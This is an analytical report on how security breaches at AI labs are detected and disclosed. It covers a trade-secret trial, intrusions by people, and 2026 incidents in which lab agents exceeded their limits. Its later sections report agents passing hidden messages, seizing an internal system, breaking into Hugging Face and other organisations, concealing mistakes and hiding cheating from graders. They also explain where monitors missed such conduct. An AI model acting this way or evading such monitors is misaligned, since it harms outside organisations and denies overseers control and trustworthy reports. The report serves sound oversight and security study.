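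In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software group about Google's internal library. Ding suggested waiting until they could talk in person, and added that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The exchange helps the prosecution because it shows a prospective employer asking for inside information about Google within three months of the first upload. It also helps the defence, because Ding distinguished between taking documents and using what an engineer has learned, which is roughly the distinction the defence wanted the jury to draw.

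On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* (Miller, 2026) reports that jurors said they were persuaded by the kind of information Ding took and how he took it. The method is much stronger evidence of theft than of espionage, because copying files in a way that evades monitoring suggests that the copier knows it is wrong but gives little indication of whom they mean to benefit.

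### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

The trial court upheld the theft convictions against every challenge. In June 2026 Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Later that month he denied Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial but postponed ruling on whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

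The difficulty with the espionage counts was proving Ding's intent at the time of the thefts. The thefts in the indictment had ended by April 2023, but most of the evidence connecting him with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn, when he was seeking state-owned companies as customers and investors and applying to a government talent programme in Shanghai. At a hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October.

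Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies since May 2022, Courthouse News reported. They also argued that his download of the same files in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime, which would mean the evidence from the autumn came in time. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government could have fixed this at trial with "a few sentences".

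On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. The ruling addressed more than the dates. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give it any secrets. Even for September to December 2023, the evidence only suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Charging the December download would therefore have solved the timing problem, but Chhabria might well have found the evidence insufficient anyway.

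Ding's incompetence also helped his defense. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), concluded that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign government.

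After the verdict, an FBI official called the case the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the acquittal made that claim out of date within seven months. The case is still good evidence that an insider stole a lab's secrets for a business venture in China. It does not establish theft for the Chinese state, so a tally of breaches by foreign governments should leave it out.

### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

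The defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. It argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show Ding intended to cause financial harm, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). It could also cite the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get the start-up going.

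On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller reported a fine of $2,500, while Business Today, in an article drawing on Reuters, reported $25,000. One figure is probably a typing error, and only the written judgment can confirm the amount. Either sum is far below the value that prosecutors put on the technology. Ding's appeal against the conviction is still pending.

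On 19 October, the U.S. government sanctioned five Chinese entities: the company that manages MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds, a partnership that one of the funds owns, and Zhisuan. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The article describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, which had not been true for two months.

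The legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, which covers foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The act does not require intent to help a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent its use. The choice of targets is a little odd. The list includes MiraclePlus, which prosecutors had presented at trial as one of the organisations Ding deceived, but not Rongshu, whose chairman had asked about Google's internal library.

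### Which thefts reach a court

Court records are the best available evidence of when a theft happened and what the thief took. In Ding's case, the dates come from logs, the FBI recovered the files, and witnesses had to explain their decisions in public. A trial can also reveal facts that a company would never volunteer, such as Fuller's decision to close the case.

But very few thefts are likely to produce such a record. Google handled the 66 files from December 2023 internally, with an interview and an affidavit. Without the tip, the matter would probably have ended there, and nobody outside Google would have known about it. The affidavit was apparently a standard form with its own abbreviation, SDA, which suggests Google uses it fairly often. It is not public how many employees have signed one or how many of them were lying.

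A trial also exposes the company's security to scrutiny. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so Ding's lawyers could spend much of the trial attacking Google's labels, access rules and monitoring. The argument failed, but it might succeed against a lab with weaker security, and that lab's lawyers could foresee this before calling the FBI. Thefts from the labs with the weakest security may therefore be the least likely to be prosecuted.

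Ding also made the prosecutors' work easier by leaving more than a thousand files in an account that the FBI could search with a warrant. If Ding had memorised the material instead, prosecutors might have struggled to prove a theft. If Ding had caught the flight on 7 January, they could still have filed charges, but a trial would have been unlikely.

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring. The Wire China described Ding's case as exactly the kind the Justice Department wanted to focus on, because it involved an alleged brazen theft of a critical technology from a critical American company. In April 2025, according to Law360, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Someone who takes the same files to an American competitor may face only a lawsuit or a private settlement.

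Even a favoured case can fail, and in July 2026 the government dropped another economic espionage prosecution after fifteen years. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, says criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result. Prosecutors and companies that expect this difficulty have good reason to pursue only the clearest thefts. The evidence of Ding's theft was unusually clear and included a public boast, a false affidavit and a complete set of logs, but Google still took 587 days to discover the theft.

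## Later breaches and who made them public

The OpenAI intrusion and Ding's theft both began before 2024, and two cases are weak evidence of how breaches at AI labs usually become public. Later cases help, as long as they are all chosen by the same rule.

The table below lists cases in which a person, rather than an AI agent acting on its own, gained or sought unauthorised access to a lab's systems or information between January 2024 and early December 2026. This includes information that a supplier held for the lab. Each case has a public account of how the news came out. The table includes accusations that no court has decided yet and, for comparison, one failed attack. It does not include every public case.

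| Lab and event | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public | Disclosure route | Did the lab confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: phishing emails to staff, which failed | 2024 | OpenAI's security team | 9 October 2024 | The lab itself | Yes |
| xAI: a former engineer, Xuechen Li, allegedly took trade secrets | 2025 | xAI | 2025 | A lawsuit | xAI made the allegation |
| OpenAI: customer data exposed in a breach at its supplier Mixpanel | 2025 | Mixpanel | 2025 | The lab itself | Yes |
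| Anthropic: outsiders used the Mythos model | April 2026 | Unclear, but probably not Anthropic | April 2026 | The press | Only that it was investigating |
| OpenAI: researchers reached its code repository | 25 July 2026 | The researchers themselves | September 2026 | Outside researchers and the press | Yes |
| OpenAI: hidden recorder in a conference room | Found 30 September 2026 | OpenAI's security team | October 2026 | A prosecution, alongside a post by OpenAI | Yes |

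OpenAI accounts for four of the six cases, but this is poor evidence that its security is worse than other labs'. Two of the four are in the table because OpenAI announced them, so a lab that kept quiet about similar events would look safer. OpenAI is also the best-known lab and probably attracts more hackers and reporters.

The three cases from 2026 became public within about two months of the event or its discovery, much faster than the 2023 intrusion or Ding's theft. These cases do not show that breaches now surface faster, because a theft that began on 1 January 2026 would not become public until October 2027 if it took as long as Ding's.

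### The unauthorised use of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security first. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord group had been using Mythos without permission since the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings.

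The group worked out where to find the model by using one member's access and stolen information about Anthropic's past practices. The member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and so already had some legitimate access. Other hackers had taken the information from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI labs with training data.

The case is hard to classify as either an intrusion or insider theft because one member had access and the others did not. It also started outside Anthropic, with the theft from Mercor. That theft would have left traces on Mercor's systems, which Anthropic's security team could not see, and at the time it may have looked like a supplier's problem. Anyone counting breaches from labs' own logs would miss that first step.

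Anthropic probably did not notice the group before Bloomberg did. Bloomberg reported that the group had used Mythos continuously and still had access when the story came out. A company that knew about the intruders would normally have shut them out, although security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn more. Anthropic also said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, which suggests that the report prompted the investigation.

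The group could use Mythos, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone copied its weights, so the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is too strong in describing the model as leaked. The difference matters because Anthropic can cut off an unauthorised user but not someone with a stolen copy. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Bloomberg's source was probably someone in the group or close to it, since few other people could have described what the group was doing with the model, and Anthropic was still investigating. If so, the public learned of this breach because that person was willing to talk. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would have had good reason to keep it secret.

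David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, then "it's already been breached by China". Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies had access to Mythos, and a capable intelligence service could probably recruit or hack one of them. The Discord group's success isn't evidence that China did so, but the case does show that Anthropic could fail to notice unauthorised use of its most closely guarded model for days or weeks.

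Journalists had already exposed one security failure involving Mythos. Fortune was the first to report that the model existed, after Anthropic left details about it in a database that anyone could open. That episode is not in the table because nobody needed unauthorised access to read the details.

### Hacktron and OpenAI's code repository

On 25 July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, got into the accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there into the company's internal code repository. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) places the researchers in India. They used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the work, and the whole effort took less than 72 hours. To prove they had access, they proposed one harmless change to the code and then stopped.

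Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* that sources told the Wall Street Journal the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". If so, Hacktron got closer to OpenAI's most valuable information than the 2023 hacker, who reportedly accessed only staff discussions. The harm was probably far smaller, though, because Hacktron's researchers say they did not read any source code. Outsiders cannot verify this, but OpenAI could check it against its own logs.

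The researchers did not test how far their access went, so it is uncertain how much a less scrupulous intruder could have taken. OpenAI keeps the code for many projects in one large repository. Erik Avakian, a security adviser, told Plumb (2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*) that this concentrates risk, because one account with broad access can expose much more than it could if the projects were separate. The researchers said that accounts like these could also have led to employees' emails and messages.

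#### Whether OpenAI noticed first

The best evidence is the timeline in the researchers' own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. All times are on 25 July, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gain control of OpenAI's public help forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI |
| 13:30–15:30 | They get into an employee's account, reach the repository, update their report and message friends at OpenAI |
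| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the problem on its side |

OpenAI had therefore received a report before the researchers touched its repository. Nothing in the timeline or the press coverage suggests that the company had noticed anything on its own, so it almost certainly learned of the breach from Hacktron.

This is limited evidence about OpenAI's monitoring. The company had at most five hours to notice the intrusion before the first report could have arrived, and during that time the researchers were on a forum that Discourse ran for OpenAI. They reached the repository in the afternoon and told OpenAI almost at once. If they hadn't, its monitoring might have caught them that evening, or never. A proper test of the monitoring would require an intruder who stayed for weeks without telling anyone.

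It would be more useful to know whether anyone got in the same way before Hacktron did. One of the two weaknesses was in software that the forum relied on. Deutscher reports that the software's developers had fixed it about a year earlier, but that Discourse had not adopted the fix. Hacktron's timeline doesn't give the age of the other weakness, which was on OpenAI's side. So for some part of that year, an intruder using the same method might have been able to reach employees' accounts. OpenAI could look for signs of this in its old logs. The published accounts report that OpenAI fixed the problem in about 14 hours, but none mentions such a search or its result.

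#### How the public found out

Hacktron's post is dated 13 September, but the Wall Street Journal was the first to report the incident, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). The Journal's article appeared on the evening of Thursday 17 September, so the researchers may have finished their post a few days before releasing it. The delay before publication was 50 or 54 days, depending on which date is right. Deutscher dates the break-in to June, which looks like a mistake, since Hacktron's own record gives July and The Express Tribune says the work started on 23 July.

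OpenAI did not announce the breach during those weeks. Its silence is less significant than it was in 2023, because companies commonly let the security researchers who report a problem publish the findings once a fix is ready. OpenAI said it had resolved the problems, according to *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), but it did not answer Plumb's request for comment.

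OpenAI also paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. It said the payment covered only the flaw on its own side, because the programme's rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum. That exclusion is why the case meets the definition of a breach even though the researchers meant no harm. It also shows a limit of bounty programmes in bringing breaches to light, because researchers who followed the rules strictly would not have tested the forum and might never have found the route to the repository.

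OpenAI evidently held no grudge against Hacktron, because on 6 November it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The arrangement is probably good for OpenAI's security and may encourage other researchers to report what they find. But the public could hear less from Hacktron, since companies usually require the testers they hire to keep their results confidential.

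Сизов reports that Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan, said anyone could now use such tools to break into a company like OpenAI for $200 a month. He understates the skill involved, since Hacktron's researchers do this for a living and chose the target themselves. But if breaking in has become that cheap, more people can do it, and most of them have no obligation to report what they find.

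### A hidden recorder and a lawsuit

In the newest case in the table, a team that checks OpenAI's San Francisco offices for listening devices found a small recorder on 30 September 2026 in a conference room used by executives, according to *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, nine days later. He has not been convicted, and the charge carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

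In Cross's fuller account, the team found the device in a routine sweep, and OpenAI's AI models then helped to analyse the data on it and identify Alfozan. Elsewhere in the same article, Cross writes that the models found the device. The difference matters for judging how labs detect insiders, because in the fuller account AI sped up the investigation, but detection depended on people regularly searching for recorders.

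The contrast with Ding's case is large, partly because the evidence was different in kind. The recorder was in a room that a limited number of people can enter, and nobody has an innocent reason to hide one there. Ding's uploads were a few entries among millions of routine ones. The nine days also exclude any time the device was in the room before it was discovered.

Dellinger (2026), in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*, relays a Financial Times report that Alfozan, a Saudi national, had mixed with senior Saudi officials. This is weak evidence that a government was behind the recorder. In Ding's case, prosecutors had far more evidence of contact with a foreign state, and the judge still found it insufficient.

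The U.S. Department of Justice published its account of the case by 14 October, and OpenAI posted about the discovery on X. The post did the company little harm, since an arrest and a court appearance would have made the matter public anyway. If OpenAI had found the recorder but could not identify who put it there, it could have kept the discovery secret, and the case does not show whether it would have done so.

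Alleged insider theft can also become public through lawsuits. In 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, over trade secrets. A company that sues chooses to make its accusation public and doesn't need to persuade a prosecutor to act, but the defendant can respond and demand documents. A complaint contains only one side's version, so it is weaker evidence than a verdict. Suing makes sense mainly when the company knows who took the information and wants a court to stop that person from using it, so lawsuits reveal almost nothing about anonymous intruders.

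In four of the six cases, the news came out because somebody identifiable was involved. Prosecutors could charge Alfozan, xAI could sue Li, Hacktron's researchers published under their own names, and someone in or near the Discord group probably spoke to Bloomberg. None of the six involves a competent spy who took something valuable and left quietly, the kind of breach least likely to become public in these ways.

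### What labs announced themselves

On 9 October 2024 OpenAI announced that a group with apparent ties to China had tried to phish its employees earlier that year. The group, which the company calls SweetSpecter, posed as a ChatGPT user asking for help and emailed malicious attachments to staff. If anyone had opened them, the group could have taken screenshots and copied data. Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached their inboxes. China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of cyberattacks from within the country.

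OpenAI announced the failed attack three months after the New York Times revealed the successful intrusion that the company had kept quiet. It included the failed attack in a report about its efforts to stop people from misusing its models, as an example of its defences working. This fits the idea that labs prefer to publish good news about their security.

OpenAI may instead have become more open in general. It made the two decisions more than a year apart, and by the second it had received embarrassing press coverage and a letter from senators asking about its security. Its response to a successful theft of its secrets after October 2024 would help distinguish the two explanations, but no such theft is publicly known.

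OpenAI itself announced the 2025 breach at Mixpanel, whose software it used to analyse how people used its website. The breach exposed information about OpenAI's customers. In such cases customers may need a warning, and the law often requires one. A notice sent to many customers will reach a journalist within hours, and the supplier may also publish its own account. Announcing first is therefore sensible even for a company that would rather say nothing.

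OpenAI may also have announced a breach of its own systems. According to technonovaplus' *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack* (2026), the company disclosed in May 2026 that it was among the victims of an attack that spread through TanStack, a collection of programming tools. The attackers' software steals company login credentials. The table omits this case because the source, a blog, is too weak. If the account is right, it is evidence against the claim that labs announce only failed attacks and losses of customer data.

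### Whether labs announce some losses more readily

The table seems to support that claim. The lab itself announced the failed attack and the loss of customer data. The other four cases, which involved a lab's own model, code, conversations or alleged trade secrets, became public through the press, researchers, prosecutors or a lawsuit.

This pattern is only weak evidence that the kind of event affects whether a lab announces it. Labs announced two of the six cases, the failed attack and the customer data case. If the kind of event made no difference, each of the 15 possible pairs would be equally likely, so the chance of seeing this one would be 1 in 15, or about 7%. That would be mildly interesting if the classification of the cases weren't open to dispute.

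| Way of counting | Cases announced by the lab | Chance that both the failed attack and the customer-data loss are among them |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table of cases | 2 of 6 | 7% |
| Adding the TanStack attack as a seventh case | 3 of 7 | 14% |
| Treating OpenAI's post about the recorder as an announcement | 3 of 6 | 20% |
| Treating both that post and xAI's lawsuit as announcements | 4 of 6 | 40% |

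Each of these choices is defensible. xAI, for example, did decide to make its accusation public. But there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two would erase the suggestive pattern.

Adding the 2023 intrusion and Ding's theft would make the pattern look stronger, with a chance of about 4% on the first way of counting. But those two cases are the reason for suspecting the pattern, so they cannot also be used to confirm it. The cases are also not independent, because OpenAI made every announcement in the table, so even a clear pattern might reflect one company's habits.

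Adding more public cases to the table would not show whether labs announce failed attacks more readily than successful ones. That depends on the share of each kind they announce, and the table contains no events that stayed secret. The true shares could even be the reverse of what the table suggests. Large companies receive phishing emails constantly. If OpenAI blocked 1,000 serious attempts in 2024 and announced one, it announced 0.1% of its failed attacks. If it suffered ten thefts of its own secrets over several years and announced one, it announced 10% of them, a share a hundred times higher. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the public record rules them out.

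The reason OpenAI's executives gave for staying silent in 2023 is better evidence. Though reported secondhand, it directly indicates that one lab decided whether to go public based on whether customer or partner data had been lost. Labs also have incentives to follow this pattern, since customers have to be told about a loss that affects them, a failed attack makes the defences look good, and announcing stolen secrets mostly brings embarrassment. Labs therefore probably announce losses of customer data more readily than losses of their own secrets. The case that they also announce failed attacks more readily is much weaker, because they probably never mention the great majority of them.

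A complete list of one lab's security incidents over a few years, showing which ones the lab had announced, would be more conclusive than any number of further press reports.

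## What labs found when they searched their own records

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched some of their own records and reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during training and testing. Although the intruders were not human, how the labs found out is still relevant to breaches by people, because it shows how long a lab can hold evidence of a serious incident before anyone there understands it.

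### How OpenAI learned about the attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. According to the report, people at the company saw signs of trouble four times before they connected the attack to their agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
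| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system; they repair it, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
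| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and connect the agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Sources disagree about when the agents got into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, gives 9 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to 11–13 July. Dubach (2026), writing on a personal site, says Hugging Face recovered records of the agents' actions from 9 July onwards, so 9 July may be the date of the first recorded action rather than the first successful break-in. Whichever date is right, the public knew about the attack within eight days and who was responsible within two weeks, far sooner than for the 2023 intrusion or Ding's theft.

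The staff who investigated the 27 June alert worked out that agents were using an internal system as a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or how much the agents' messages mattered. The people deciding whether it was safe to resume testing were therefore unaware of something others at the company had known for at least eight days.

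Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision to let the June test continue. It was a bad decision in hindsight, but the test measured how well agents could hack, so suspicious network activity may have looked like part of the exercise.

#### Whether OpenAI or Hugging Face knew first

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". Forlini concluded that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face announced the attack. The technical report makes the two accounts mostly compatible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody there linked it to Hugging Face.

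OpenAI's staff made the link a day later, when they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked OpenAI which company knew first. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Within OpenAI, the team learned of the behaviour behind the attack in late May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July. The company has said that it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

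OpenAI's prompt announcement is weak evidence that a lab will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already told the police and the public about the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. OpenAI's first statement also left out the warnings from May, June and early July. Its executives described some of this history at a security conference on 5 August, after the organisers asked the company to speak, and the 27 June alert appeared in the report three weeks later.

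### Anthropic's look-back search

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April.

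The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months, and a search found it in about a day. Google also found Ding's uploads quickly once it looked. Anthropic was unlikely to have found the three incidents by chance, because they involved only six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Someone reading 100 randomly chosen runs a day would have needed about 200 days, on average, to reach the first of the six.

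Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public three days later. It had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in. This is much better evidence of openness than OpenAI's announcement, because Anthropic revealed incidents that apparently nobody else knew about. By Lemieux and Abouzeid's reading, California's reporting law probably did not require it to. But journalists were already asking about runaway agents, and Anthropic had to warn the victims, who could then have spoken publicly. A lab that finds an old theft of its own training methods has no victim to warn, so it does not face that risk of exposure.

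#### The fourth incident

In August, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, when they came across a set that the July search had missed. It included records of a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

The first search found three of at least four incidents, or at most 75%. The share would be lower if others remain undiscovered; if there were ten in all, for example, it would be 30%. The first three incidents involved six runs and the fourth involved one, so counted by runs, the search found six of at least seven, or at most 86%.

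Neither percentage measures how well the search recognised incidents in the records it examined. Anthropic had an AI agent search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a whole set of transcripts and, as far as the published account shows, overlooked the January incident rather than examining and wrongly dismissing it. Leaving out a set of records would also matter in a search for human intruders, since some of their traces are in suppliers' logs, as with the theft from Mercor.

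Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This result is reassuring about serious incidents of the same type, since a search of several thousand times as many transcripts found no more of them. It is less informative about other types, because the first scan set aside the 98% of transcripts that showed no sign of internet access and could easily have missed misconduct that stayed inside Anthropic's systems. The result also doesn't cover less severe incidents. And because one company ran both searches and used AI for both, they may have missed the same incidents, which makes it harder to use the overlap between them to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

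Anthropic found such a blind spot when it tested a different tool, a set of new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most serious of the original three incidents because the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Publishing quickly had another drawback. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. The basic facts of who had broken into what did not change. A lab's first account of a breach by humans is probably also more reliable about what happened than about why.

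### The incident at Meta

Meta reportedly had an incident too. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported on 11 August that all three labs' incidents involved the same outside company, which builds security tests. This is weaker evidence than a lab's own report. The vendor's involvement also cannot fully explain what happened at OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. If the report is right, it may concern a different OpenAI incident.

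Anthropic has confirmed that the same partner, Irregular, built the tests in all four of its incidents. Neither company knew that the tests were connected to the internet. If Meta's incident had the same cause, it would not be independent evidence that labs overlook incidents, because one supplier's error could have affected several labs at once. Searching such a supplier's records might also reveal incidents at labs that have not looked for them.

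### How much the monitors covered

Lemieux and Abouzeid, citing OpenAI's own notices, report that the company's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases of misbehaviour. In one case, models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and the monitor detected this six weeks later.

If a monitor reads a random 20% of the samples and recognises the behaviour whenever it appears in them, it has a 20% chance of catching something that happens once. If the behaviour occurs in ten separate samples, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Partial monitoring is therefore reasonably good at finding repeated behaviour but likely to miss isolated events. The six-week delay probably had another cause as well, because the models often followed the instructions to conceal mistakes, and a random fifth of the samples should soon have included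 examples.

Coverage was worse for the attack on Hugging Face, so the 20% figure does not apply to it. The monitors read a model's written reasoning, and according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, none was running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI confirms that it had concentrated this monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and not on research. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack after studying that attack. The alerts in June and July came from tools that watched the network and account use, so the company had some warning even without reading the agents' reasoning.

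Broader monitoring helps only if the software can recognise a theft. Google's software recorded Ding's uploads but did not recognise them as theft, so a lab could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of uploads and still miss a similar case.

### How the counts grew

Several first counts from the summer of 2026 turned out to be too low. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected most of the later figures below.

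| What was counted | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Outside organisations affected by OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face (21 July) | OpenAI was notifying dozens of third parties (September) |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | 3 (30 July) | 4 (9 September) |
| Secrets stolen from Hugging Face | About a quarter of the later count | The number found by decoding the data as the attackers had |
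| Earliest known activity of this kind | May 2026 | March 2026, and possibly November 2025 |

The increase in the first row was gradual. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, plus a few accounts in other tests. It later said that reviewing all its agents' logs would take months. The jump to dozens overstates the growth in serious break-ins, because a company may receive a notice about something minor, such as an agent using a password that was already public.

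The dates in the last row come from Transluce, an independent laboratory that studied public records on urlquery.net. It has tied only some of the activity it found to OpenAI's agents. But its work shows that an outsider can find traces that predate anything a lab has announced, if the intruder left them somewhere public.

All four first counts were too low, even though the people who made them had good access to the evidence and a strong reason to look. A first count of human breaches at a lab would probably be too low as well. More searching does not always raise a count, however, as Anthropic's wider search showed.

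### What outside assessors could not see

OpenAI arranged for METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They were asked to assess how the models behaved, but not why staff had failed to act on the warnings, so the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of that failure. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings. It hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that often lets a company keep such work confidential.

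METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an assessor's access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can criticise the report's reasoning, but they have little chance of discovering an incident the company left out.

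Giving outside investigators greater access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different subject, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. An inquiry into stolen algorithmic secrets would face the same problem, because publishing a detailed description of the secrets would reveal them to everyone.

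Anthropic agreed to broader terms for the review of its four incidents. METR could examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with METR. An assessor with this access can look for incidents the company has not reported. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks. The prospect of outside review had already helped, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR.

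### From AI agents to human intruders

A breach by a person can go unrecognised in the same ways. Staff may see a warning and fail to pass it on, or dismiss it as normal activity. A company may also not search its records until an outsider gives it a reason. Google searched its records after a tip, and Anthropic did so after another lab's announcement.

Victims sometimes disclose attacks first, as Hugging Face did, but they are not a dependable source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack log, yet the company's systems initially failed to treat the signals as urgent and alert the on-call team, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and thefts like those from OpenAI and Google have no outside victim who could notice them.

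Human thieves are also harder to find in the records than AI agents. An agent under test usually leaves a transcript of its actions and often of its reasoning, while a skilled intruder may delete logs and will not leave a written plan. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but none of the attempts the company found altered the logs its monitors use.

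These differences suggest that labs miss a larger share of human breaches than of agent incidents. The main reason to doubt this is that labs may guard their most valuable systems much more closely than their test environments. Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so an intruder trying to steal model weights might face far better monitoring than these agents did. The 75% figure therefore cannot be used as a detection rate for theft.

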